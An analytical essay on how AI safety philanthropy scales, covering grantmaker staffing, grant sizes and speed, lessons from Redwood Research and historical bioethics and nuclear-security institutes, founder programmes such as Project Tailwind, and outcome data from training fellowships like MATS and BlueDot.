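That budget is the rough estimate of philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2026, and newer figures make it more plausible. Coefficient Giving reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The amounts Manifund expects from 13 funders add up to about $1.85 billion, though that total includes some double counting.

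Muehlhauser's range is realistic for the people who investigate grants. Mendel's team had three investigators in late 2025 and expected to make more than $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million each. But the range leaves out the managers who train investigators, and the lawyers and operations staff who get the money to recipients. Much of their work depends on the number of grants rather than their size. Manifund's staff figures for Coefficient Giving give a fuller estimate. The last column applies the same rates to the extra $2.4 billion a year that Anthropic's founders might provide.

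| Money moved per person per year | People needed for $1.6 billion | People needed for an extra $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (Muehlhauser's upper figure) | 16 | 24 |
| $30 million (his lower figure) | 53 | 80 |
| $23 million (Coefficient Giving's 43 staff on AI teams) | 69 | 103 |
| $13 million (the same, with a share of its support staff) | 120 | 180 |

All four rates measure dollars, not the quality of decisions. Two Coefficient Giving grantmakers recently recommended a single two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, while months of searching for a founder may end in a $1 million grant. Muehlhauser was also writing a job advertisement, so he had a reason to emphasize how much a recruit could do.

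Some readers doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was limiting funding. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could absorb another $10 million. He pointed out that the fund's temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

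Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving, or because its extra plans are worthwhile but fall below the funder's bar. It may also have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting in the queue. More grantmakers would help only in the last two cases, by reconsidering organisations sooner and shortening the queue, so Alexander's objection is partly right. Muehlhauser's better argument is that the new recruits would spend most of their time deciding what the field lacks and finding founders, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund barely attempts.

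As another commenter noted, that argument depends on whether grantmakers can create good projects, not just pick them. The public evidence on this question is mostly anecdotes like Mendel's. The evidence that waiting for applications isn't enough is better. Peter Favaloro, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that staff shortages had held back its technical grants. He also wrote that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

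Funders also face limits on hiring. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline in May 2026 because it had too few applications, but a commenter later posted a rejection email from the same round in which the organisation reported receiving over 1,500. Both statements could be true, because probably far fewer applicants already knew the field and could judge a founder. Muehlhauser said that new graduates often do well in the job, but that the organisation needs more experienced managers before it can take on many more of them, which is Penrose's limit applied to the funder itself. Mendel accepts that his team may have set its hiring bar too high, but he expects that a much lower one would do lasting damage.

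### Larger grants and shorter investigations

Making larger grants is the quickest way for the same staff to give out more money. Manifund counted 232 grants for 2025, averaging $1.8 million, in Coefficient Giving's public lists for its two main AI-related funds. The 88 grants listed so far for 2026 average $3.3 million. The lists are incomplete, and both smaller and very large grants may be added later. They omit Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving also says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026.

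Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. For example, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It has closed one request for proposals so that staff can work on creating new organisations, and handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot. It is also looking for founders through Project Tailwind. It says staff time is still its main constraint.

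This favours organisations that grantmakers already know. A funder can give a trusted laboratory $70 million after a fairly short investigation, but investigating an unfamiliar applicant who wants $200,000 may take more work than the grant seems to justify. Large grants also shift the hiring problem to the recipient, which has to find good uses for the money and enough people to carry them out.

The OpenAI Foundation is an example of a funder whose money arrived before its staff. Manifund expects it to make about $250 million in grants related to AI safety in 2026, but could find only three publicly named people on its AI resilience team. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of these grants. By 1 November it had not published a list of them or given AI safety groups a way to apply.

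### Whether the next grant down the list is worse

If a funder ranks its applications well, each extra dollar goes to a slightly worse project than the last. How much worse depends on how accurate the ranking is and how quickly quality falls. The best data come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. According to Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, panels of scientists score each application, and the NIH funds proposals in order of score until the year's budget runs out. The scores are percentiles, and an application at the 5th percentile is among the best 5%.

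*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, and counted the publications, citations and patents they produced. Among these grants, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. The relationship held after adjusting for each scientist's past publications, past grants, institution and career stage, so the panels were doing more than rewarding famous names. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, a grant was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to produce a patent for every ten points worse it scored.

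Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that scored at the 20th percentile or better because the NIH now funds few applications outside that range. Grants with better scores still tended to produce more, but the score explained only about 1% of the variation in output between grants. If scores and output both followed bell curves, a correlation that weak would mean that the better-scored of two grants was more productive about 53% of the time.

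The two results are compatible, because scores can help predict the average outcome of a thousand grants while being almost useless for predicting the outcome of any one of them. Li and Agha's estimate is more relevant to a funder deciding how far down the list to go, since that decision depends on averages. Suppose a funder supports the best tenth of its applications and a larger budget lets it fund the next tenth as well. The additional grants score about ten points worse, roughly one standard deviation in these data, so each would earn about 15% fewer citations. The penalty would be mild, since making twice as many grants would still produce 85% more citations.

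Fang and colleagues' result matters more to a funder choosing between two good applications, because it suggests that weeks spent ranking good applications against each other are mostly wasted. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) go further and propose a lottery among the applications that reviewers judge worthwhile.

Catastrophic-risk funders should expect a steeper fall in quality than the NIH figures show. Neither study had data on what rejected applicants would have achieved, so both provide little evidence about a funder that supports applicants far below its previous cutoff. The NIH also draws on a huge pool of trained scientists, while a small field can run out of experienced applicants within a few dozen grants. A badly run policy campaign or a careless biology project can also leave the world worse off, which citation counts can't show because they never go below zero.

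On the other hand, a small field's list of possible grants can change quickly. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but in 2024 he found more than twice as many applications, and they were consistently better. As Mendel's team tripled its staff, its yearly grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, and the team judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. The team was assessing its own work within a year or so of making the grants, but its conclusion is plausible because each new grantmaker opened up an area the team had neglected and didn't have to go further down the old list.

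Applicants for the smallest grants may still be short of money. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 applications, nearly three times as many as it could fund. But Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, warns that the best projects that are easy to understand probably have money already, so those still looking for money may be ones that other funders examined and declined. He advises donors to back people they know about but other funders don't.

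### Fast grants with few checks

Skipping most checks is easiest to justify when grants are small. Suppose a ten-hour investigation costs $1,000, that 30% of grants would otherwise achieve nothing, and that the investigation catches half of those. It would then save 15% of the grant money on average, so it would pay for itself only on grants above about $6,700. The average saving would be $450 on a $3,000 grant and $15,000 on a $100,000 grant.

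BlueDot's smallest grants fit this reasoning. Applicants spend about 15 minutes on the form and get a decision in five days on average. Manifund reports that BlueDot had made 1,181 of these grants by 1 November 2026, for a total of $3.5 million, or about $3,000 each. Its career-transition grants average nearly $60,000, and applicants wait 12 days for a decision. One organisation can therefore make over a thousand grants quickly, but these figures don't measure how much good research came of them.

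At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculators make quick grants that determine which applications the recommenders are sure to consider. Mowshowitz, who has used both sides of the system, thought this filter greatly raised the standard of the 2024 round. The field had also grown since 2021, so the filter doesn't explain all of the improvement. Speculators get more money to give if the recommenders later agree with their choices, so those with poor judgement gradually lose influence.

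Deciding quickly makes mistakes harder to undo. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation because of the researcher's public statements, but it had already paid him a speculation grant. A funder making a fast decision also has to rely on what it can check quickly, which is usually reputation. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the mathematics institute that won approval in 12 days, holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and few first-time applicants have a comparable credential.

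The arithmetic above also includes only wasted money, not harm. A $3,000 grant can't waste more than $3,000, but it could pay for an experiment whose published method helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. Funders can reasonably skip most questions about whether a small project will succeed, but they still have to ask whether it could do harm.

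## How research organisations are founded and managed

To turn a grant into research, an organisation must hire people, give them something worth working on and pay them on time. When grants are larger and made faster, more of this work falls to founders, many of whom have never managed anyone.

### What a new group needs besides money

A founder persuades a funder and the first few employees that the group should exist, and then usually runs it. A research lead chooses the questions and decides when to abandon a project. One person can do both jobs in a group of five, but each job grows with every hire. Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks develop during training, divided the work when it launched in 2023. *Announcing Timaeus* named Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, as research director, and another founder became executive director.

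MATS, a programme that places newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, employs research managers to give feedback, see projects through and advise people on their careers. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement for the job, requires two to five years of experience in research, project management or people management. Groups can therefore recruit some managers, but not research leads, from outside the field.

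Operations staff handle payroll, accounts, recruitment and the office. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs events, lists a chief operating officer, a head of finance, a finance manager, a business operations manager and a recruiter on its staff page, *Team*. A group of six can't afford five such people, so the founder does most of this work at night.

A group also needs to register as a charity, join a university or work under a fiscal sponsor, which is an existing charity that receives the group's grants and handles much of the paperwork. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders says that the smallest grants are open to people without a legal entity, but anyone seeking more than $2 million needs an entity or a sponsor, or has to be ready to arrange one quickly.

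A research group needs a cash reserve because funders sometimes pay late or not at all. The FTX Future Fund promised $6.6 million to Redwood Research and collapsed before paying any of it. A group that spends $5 million a year needs $2.5 million in the bank to survive a six-month gap in funding. A reserve also lets a founder refuse a grant whose conditions would distort the research.

### What went wrong as Redwood Research grew

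Redwood's early growth is unusually well documented, because anonymous critics described it in 2023 and Nate Thomas, then its chief executive, replied in public.

| Date | Size | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 10 staff | First grant of $10 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Peak, before the 2023 critique | 15 researchers, or 20 with interns | Second grant of $10 million, in 2022 |
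| Early 2023 | 10 researchers | About 10 people had left, through several rounds of layoffs and other departures |
| September 2025 | About 10 FTEs | A smaller team working on the control of AI systems |

The first and last rows count all staff and the middle ones only researchers, so the real peak was somewhat higher than the table shows. Redwood was also spending about a third of its money on running Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups. It brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a temporary programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Redwood had 10 to 15 researchers, so even if all of them supervised, there were two to five juniors per researcher. The critics said that many of these projects failed for lack of mentoring, and that Redwood planned to drop interpretability within six months anyway.

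Thomas wrote that trying to grow too quickly was the most important error Redwood had made. It strained inexperienced managers and gave some employees a worse time than they had expected. He traced the error to Redwood's decision to start hiring before it knew exactly what kind of research it wanted to produce, or had shown that it could produce it reliably. This is an extreme form of Penrose's limit, since the existing team had few established practices to pass on.

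He had respectable reasons for expanding Redwood. AI safety was a confusing field, and he worried that waiting for clarity would slow down learning and deny people the chance to contribute. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board and was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, warned him more than once about growing, as did Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, but Redwood expanded anyway. A funder with a board seat can foresee problems, but its warnings are less persuasive when its grants are large enough to pay for the expansion.

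The critics put more of the blame on a lack of senior researchers. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics compared to having just finished a doctorate. In one of its first projects, Redwood tried to train a language model never to write about people getting injured, but the team still found failures in randomly chosen samples. The critics thought specialists could have predicted this from almost a decade of similar failures. Thomas replied that his team had read that literature and consulted experts, though he accepted that the team had made important mistakes. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a senior researcher might have stopped the project sooner and a smaller team would have lost less when it stopped.

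Ordinary administration suffered too. One person working on a short contract learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended it early, asked several staff whether this was a dismissal, and got no reply. After speaking to Buck Shlegeris, another of Redwood's leaders, the person attributed it to a communication problem. Such problems become more likely as a group grows, because the number of pairs of colleagues rises much faster than the headcount, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among 20. Somebody has to notice that what everyone used to learn over lunch now requires a meeting or a written procedure.

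Redwood's reputation recovered after it shrank. After their first paper on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, its leaders seriously considered closing it and joining AI companies. They kept it open, and Coefficient Giving now credits it with pioneering that line of research. Redwood's new two-year grant provides at least $35 million a year, several times what it received during its first expansion. The grant will test Thomas's diagnosis, because this time Redwood has an agenda it has shown it can carry out. Epoch AI is in a similar position, roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million over three years.

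Redwood's history is a good reason for funders to ask a fast-growing group what its last ten recruits produced before paying for ten more. But one laboratory can't establish a general rule, and Redwood might have struggled in its first two years at any size.

### University centres and independent nonprofits

A founder who sets up a research group within a university can use the university's legal entity, payroll department and respected name from the first day. In return, the university gets a say in most of the group's important decisions.

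| | University centre | Independent nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and pay | Follow the university's rules and salary scales | The director and board decide |
| Junior researchers | Come partly from the university's own students | Have to come from elsewhere |
| If grants stop | Professors usually keep their posts, but contract staff don't | Everyone depends on the reserve |
| Who can close it | The university | The board |

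Research nonprofits can pay much more than universities. Critics of Redwood Research estimated that its junior and mid-level research engineers earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher in the same area. Higher salaries can help a nonprofit hire people whom a university would lose to industry, but the same grant then pays for fewer people.

Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969 as an independent institute for bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, reports that the Rockefeller Foundation provided much of its initial funding. Callahan had expected a staff of four or five at most, but the centre soon outgrew that. It hired researchers, held workshops, invited visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading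 journal.

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 with money from the Kennedy Foundation. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. An independent institute could hardly have gathered so many students so quickly, since it can't award degrees. The Kennedy Institute's early recruits also wrote the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, two of the most influential texts in bioethics.

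Both institutes could recruit theologians and philosophers who already knew how to do scholarly work on ethics. The institutes also met a demand that nobody else was meeting. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and they needed teachers and textbooks. Courts and government commissions wanted advice at about the same time, and American doctors' organisations had shown little interest in giving it.

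Europe provides a rough comparison. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that European doctors faced the same new technologies but kept their authority over medical ethics, and that bioethicists had much less influence there. Muehlhauser concludes that the American funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" with the results. He chose his cases partly because good sources existed, which favours fields that succeeded, so his account probably omits institutes that grew quickly and achieved nothing.

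Nuclear security research also grew through universities. From the 1970s the Ford Foundation paid for centres on arms control and international security, including those at Harvard and Stanford. At Harvard, the biochemist Paul Doty started a programme in 1973 where scientists and political scientists could work together on weapons policy. The programme launched the journal *International Security* in 1976 and became a permanent centre of the Kennedy School of Government in 1978.

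The MacArthur Foundation set up its own programme in 1984, largely because Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had been science adviser to President Kennedy, took a personal interest. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, the programme aimed to bring new people and disciplines into independent research. To direct the programme, Wiesner recruited Ruth Adams from the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from opposite sides of the Cold War. They spent the first year debating whether to concentrate on nuclear weapons or on the causes of war in general, and settled on a flexible approach.

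MacArthur supported institutions and also gave research and writing grants to individuals, including journalists and activists. In the late 1980s it paid for American scientists and environmentalists to take measurements aboard a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles, a project that John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser, doubted anyone else would have funded. By 2023, when MacArthur was leaving the field, it had made nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550 million, or $275,000 each on average. Coefficient Giving's recent average of $3.3 million is 12 times as much, before adjusting for inflation. A grant of MacArthur's typical size could support a scholar who already had a desk and a library, but a founder starting from nothing needs far more. MacArthur's figures and successes come from the foundation's own history, which includes little about grants that failed.

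A research centre can close after falling out with its university, as the Future of Humanity Institute did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic groups to study catastrophic risks from AI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for it over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring. According to the institute's closing statement, its parent faculty, the Faculty of Philosophy, froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

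Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the institute almost from the beginning, wrote in its final report that it had put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. Both accounts come from the institute's side, and the faculty might describe the dispute differently. But no funder could get around the hiring freeze by giving more money while the institute stayed where it was. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had started inside the institute, became an independent nonprofit in 2021 and kept operating after the institute closed.

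### Whether founders are the scarcest people

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in September 2023 that there should be more AI safety organisations. He thought many capable people wanted to work on the problem and existing groups weren't growing fast enough to hire them. He admitted that having just founded an organisation made him biased. In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, argued that the field undervalues founders. In his view, researchers and writers get more status than people who build organisations, so too few people with the right abilities try to start one. Kidd may be biased too, because MATS trains potential founders.

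Others think senior researchers or grantmakers are scarcer than founders. Timaeus's founders wrote in *Announcing Timaeus* that the field was short of senior researchers and mentors, which would limit a new organisation as much as an old one. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that the shortage is of grantmakers, although part of its case is that grantmakers find founders. Coefficient Giving advises some would-be founders to join an existing group, which may already have the expertise, relationships and reputation their project needs. It also invites them to propose new teams inside such groups.

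Redwood's experience supports both sides. Redwood was an existing organisation that tried to take on many promising people at once and couldn't manage them, as Hobbhahn's argument would lead us to expect. But it struggled because its leaders had too little management experience, and the leaders of an even newer group would probably have less. Splitting 20 inexperienced people into four organisations of five would have kept each one easy to run, but each would have had to keep its own accounts and find its own research lead.

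More than a handful of people are willing to found organisations. MATS says that 10% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. If 300 people graduated before then, that would be 30 founders but fewer start-ups, since many have more than one founder. The figure is MATS's own and doesn't measure how good the start-ups are. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a new track for founders and field-builders. MATS's new residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year, also has places for people starting an organisation.

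A founder who leaves a safety laboratory takes a mentor away from it, but one who comes from a university department or a technology company adds to the field's experienced people. Kidd's argument looks strongest for people outside the field, because they are the least likely to consider founding an organisation in it unless somebody asks them.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind in 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations, and it thinks that many good candidates currently work at the leading AI companies. *Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. The project offers grants in three sizes.

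| Stage | Amount | Usual period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch the organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not fixed | Back an exceptional founding team, or expand a group with a strong record |

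Applicants to Coefficient Giving describe their record and their plan. Automatic filters reject proposals that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. Promising applicants have a short meeting with staff, who aim to decide quickly afterwards. Founders can pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries, and a for-profit company can apply if its work serves a charitable purpose.

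The pre-seed stage addresses Redwood's original mistake by funding a small team to find out what it can do before it hires many people. But a founder who makes good progress can apply for the next stage after only three months, which may be long enough to show that a piece of software works or that a government office wants advice, but is rarely long enough to show that a research agenda is sound.

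Seed funding can allow an organisation to grow very fast. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in total, $20 million would support about 27 people for three years or 53 people for 18 months. Spending on computing would lower both numbers, but even 27 is more people than Redwood's research team had at its peak, including interns. Coefficient Giving could reduce the danger of growing too fast by releasing the money in stages as each group of recruits settles in.

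The shortest pre-seed grants usually last nine months, so the first will not run out before mid-2027. The number of grants made before then will measure how many founders applied and impressed Coefficient Giving, but not how well their organisations work.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

The new Mathematical AI Safety Institute is trying to recruit the entire mathematics profession. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields Medallist whose $10 million grant took 12 days to approve, decided to found it just after taking leave from the University of Toronto to join OpenAI. His co-founder, Andrew Critch, comes from an established AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

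*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes the institute's plan to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with the people who build the most advanced AI models. The institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027, when its first semester of research begins, and to have 30 to 100 by September. Its founders hope that mathematicians can help develop a theory of how AI systems learn and make decisions, so that people have better reasons to trust those systems.

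According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute belongs to no university but will run like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. When peer review would delay an idea, it will publish lecture notes or blog posts instead. This saves months, and mathematicians can check a proof without a journal. It is harder to check whether a theorem is useful for understanding a real AI system, and mathematicians who are new to the subject may not be the best judges of that.

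At the upper end of the plan, with 30 people from January 2027 and 100 from September, the initial $10 million grant would run out by about mid-November, assuming $250,000 per person per year. With 10 people and then 30 on the same dates, it would last until about October 2028. According to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview with Tsimerman for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the institute was still looking for more funders in November 2026.

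Hiring professors for a semester avoids some of the usual risks of fast growth. Professors know how to do research without close supervision, and most have permanent posts to return to if the money runs out. But a semester is a short time to learn a new field and contribute to it. If most of the professors then leave, the institute will have to teach the basics to a new group each term, and only those who stay longer will be able to help Critch teach them.

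## How new researchers are recruited and trained

Most people who enter AI safety still have to learn how to do research, unlike the professors whom the Mathematical AI Safety Institute is recruiting. Kairos and Constellation, which both run programmes for these newcomers, say that more than 20 research fellowships have launched in the past few years. They expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the field in September 2025.

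### From a first course to a first job

Many newcomers begin with an online course. BlueDot Impact's courses are free, take 25 to 40 hours, and include group discussions of the readings. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us* page, more than 10,000 people have taken one.

The next step is a small project under supervision. SPAR, a part-time programme run by Kairos, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. SPAR says that most projects take 5 to 20 hours a week and that many successful participants had never done research before. The programme has grown quickly. *Founding Generalist*, a 2025 job advertisement from Kairos, reported just over 300 participants, and the latest round is expected to have 500 or more.

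The next step is a full-time fellowship. At MATS, a fellow and a mentor agree on a project in the first few weeks of a 12-week programme. The fellow then writes a research plan, checks in regularly with the mentor and a research manager, and presents a poster at the end. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. The Anthropic Fellows Program is similar, but its projects last four months and follow Anthropic's priorities.

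Employers use these fellowships as extended job interviews. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's reference, than on credentials or publications.

| Programme | Time required | Recent size | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact courses | 25 to 40 hours | More than 10,000 people in total | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
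| SPAR | 5 to 20 hours a week | More than 400 people per round | About 80 people from all Kairos programmes traced to full-time jobs |
| MATS | 12 weeks, often followed by 6 to 12 months | 120 fellows in summer 2026 | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | New cohorts in May and July 2026 | More than 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic |

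These outcomes aren't comparable. If 25% of all BlueDot Impact's graduates had found impactful roles, that would be about 2,500 people, more than twice the AI safety headcount, so BlueDot must be using a wide definition or describing only some of its graduates. The 80 people whom Kairos traced are about 8% of the 1,000 or more it has trained, but it called the search shallow, and many participants had only just finished. Anthropic's figure measures how well the programme recruits for Anthropic. More than 80% of its first cohort also produced papers, which is better evidence about research.

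### MATS by cohort

MATS has published the most detailed figures. The applications below come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the other columns from MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Completed applications | Average mentor rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher | Alumni with a publication by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
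| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 7.2 | 22% | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 7.3 | 33% | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 7.2 | 25% | 59% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 7.5 | 40% | 14% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | Too early | Too early | Too early |

The last column combines fellows who left after 12 weeks with those who stayed for the extension. Its figures fall mostly because the later cohorts have had little time to publish.

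MATS reported 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and its *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It has nearly doubled in size by recruiting five times as many mentors, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from 3.2 to 1.2. Longterm Wiki, a less reliable source, gives 98 fellows and 57 mentors for summer 2025, or 1.7 fellows per mentor, which fits the trend. These ratios may overstate the fall in how many fellows each mentor supervises if several mentors now share the same fellows.

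MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for the summer 2026 program, excluding a few duplicate applications. An AI model screened 2,203 applications and passed 1,991. A second round of AI scoring, based on research, technical and social skills, cut these to 804. Mentors then reviewed the people who had applied to work with them and ranked 189, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Overall, 5.7% of applicants got offers, compared with 6.4% of those interested in experimental work and 3.8% of those interested in policy.

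MATS says it gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing time, housing, meals and travel. The stipends and computing time alone cost $3.2 million for 120 fellows. A reader comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* implies that adding one fellow used to cost only $20,000 to $25,000, so the cost per fellow has probably risen. Even at $60,000 each, three cohorts of 120 would cost about $22 million a year, which is little for a field that may receive $1.6 billion. It is harder to add mentors by spending more, since those at MATS are volunteers.

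Good data on what fellows do later is scarcer. MATS followed up its 36-fellow spring 2024 extension and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD and 17% had no job yet. A later survey of 123 alumni is hard to use because MATS reports in the text that 50 to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but in the table it gives at least 90% for every cohort since summer 2024.

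### How much of this the programmes caused

Some MATS alumni would have entered AI safety anyway, so even if 80% of alumni work in the field, MATS did not necessarily add 80 researchers for every 100 fellows. When MATS asked fellows in one early cohort what they might have done otherwise, allowing several answers, half said they might have spent the summer on independent research. In a later survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined would probably have found another way into the field.

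Alumni surveys also miss people who don't reply, and those with disappointing careers have less reason to reply. MATS's 2024 survey had a response rate of 46%. A comparison with MATS's publication records suggests that between 31% and 41% of the three most recent cohorts replied to the 2025 survey. Among the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, about 74% of respondents reported a publication, and in a later count, about 76% of all alumni from those cohorts had one. By this rough measure, respondents don't look unusually productive, though non-respondents had several more months to publish before the count.

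Another problem is that a fellow who gets a job may have displaced an equally good candidate. In that case, the programme has not increased the number of researchers in the field.

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two had published the response rate behind their outcome figures, and one its full cost per outcome. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and wasn't in the audit, responded by publishing its own assessment, including a response rate and costs. The assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it aimed to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

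BlueDot's study of its 2022 course comes closest to estimating the effect of training. The course accepted 342 people at a cost of £440 each. When they applied, 18 were working on AI safety, and about two years later 123 were, an increase of 105. BlueDot compared these people's later careers with the plans in their applications and found that 85 of the 105 had already wanted to work on AI safety. It judged that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The course cost about £1,400 for each additional person working on AI safety, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 who had not already wanted to.

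Even £7,500 would be cheap, but the comparison could overstate or understate the course's effect. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and drew many people to the subject without any course, so some of the 20 might have come anyway. Some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without help.

A better comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one. Programmes score their applicants, and someone just below the cutoff probably differs little from someone just above it. If the people above it do much better afterwards, the programme is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study research grants and start-up programmes. A training programme could do the same with its old scores and public career records, if it had permission to use the applicants' data.

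MATS could start by comparing the 126 people it offered places with the 63 on its waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second worked on AI safety 18 months later, a comparison of groups that size would have about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. It would probably not detect a difference of ten percentage points, so several programmes would have to pool their data to do so. Comparing the two groups as a whole would also somewhat overstate MATS's effect, because mentors ranked the people with offers higher.

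The method measures the effect on applicants near the cutoff and provides little evidence about the strongest ones. The audit's compiler replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is plausible, though a good mentor might still change what they work on. The method also doesn't show whether an employer would have found someone equally good, which would require asking employers who their second choice was.

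Ryan Kidd of MATS was wary of a stricter test, in which the programme would choose among good applicants at random. He wrote that mentors choose their own fellows and volunteer their time, that results take 6 to 18 months, and that the field may not have many years. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. Kidd also said that MATS mainly tries to bring people into the field sooner, and that Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's results in detail but hasn't published them. Published data on how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first AI safety job would directly test whether MATS brings people in sooner.

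### What the measured ratios allow

MATS's figures allow rough estimates of three inputs to the mentor-limit formula, g = smp − a: the share of the field that mentors (s), the number of trainees per mentor per year (m) and the share of trainees who stay (p). MATS's 100 mentors equal about 17% of the 600 technical FTEs in the headcount. They took an average of 1.2 fellows each in summer 2026. The share who stay could be the 80% that MATS reports or the 61% from its 2024 extension.

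Nobody has measured the remaining inputs, so the table keeps the earlier assumptions: 10% attrition, a three-year wait before entrants can mentor, and 20% of those who remain becoming mentors.

| Fellows per mentor per year | First-year growth if 80% stay | Long-run growth if 80% stay | First-year growth if 61% stay | Long-run growth if 61% stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (one cohort a year) | 6% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
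| 2.4 (two cohorts) | 22% | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| 3.2 (one cohort at the winter 2023–24 ratio) | 32% | 14% | 22% | 11% |
| 3.6 (three cohorts) | 38% | 17% | 27% | 12% |

*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced that MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Few mentors are likely to take new fellows in all three, because most fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months and their mentors have to keep supervising them. The first two rows of the table are therefore the most realistic.

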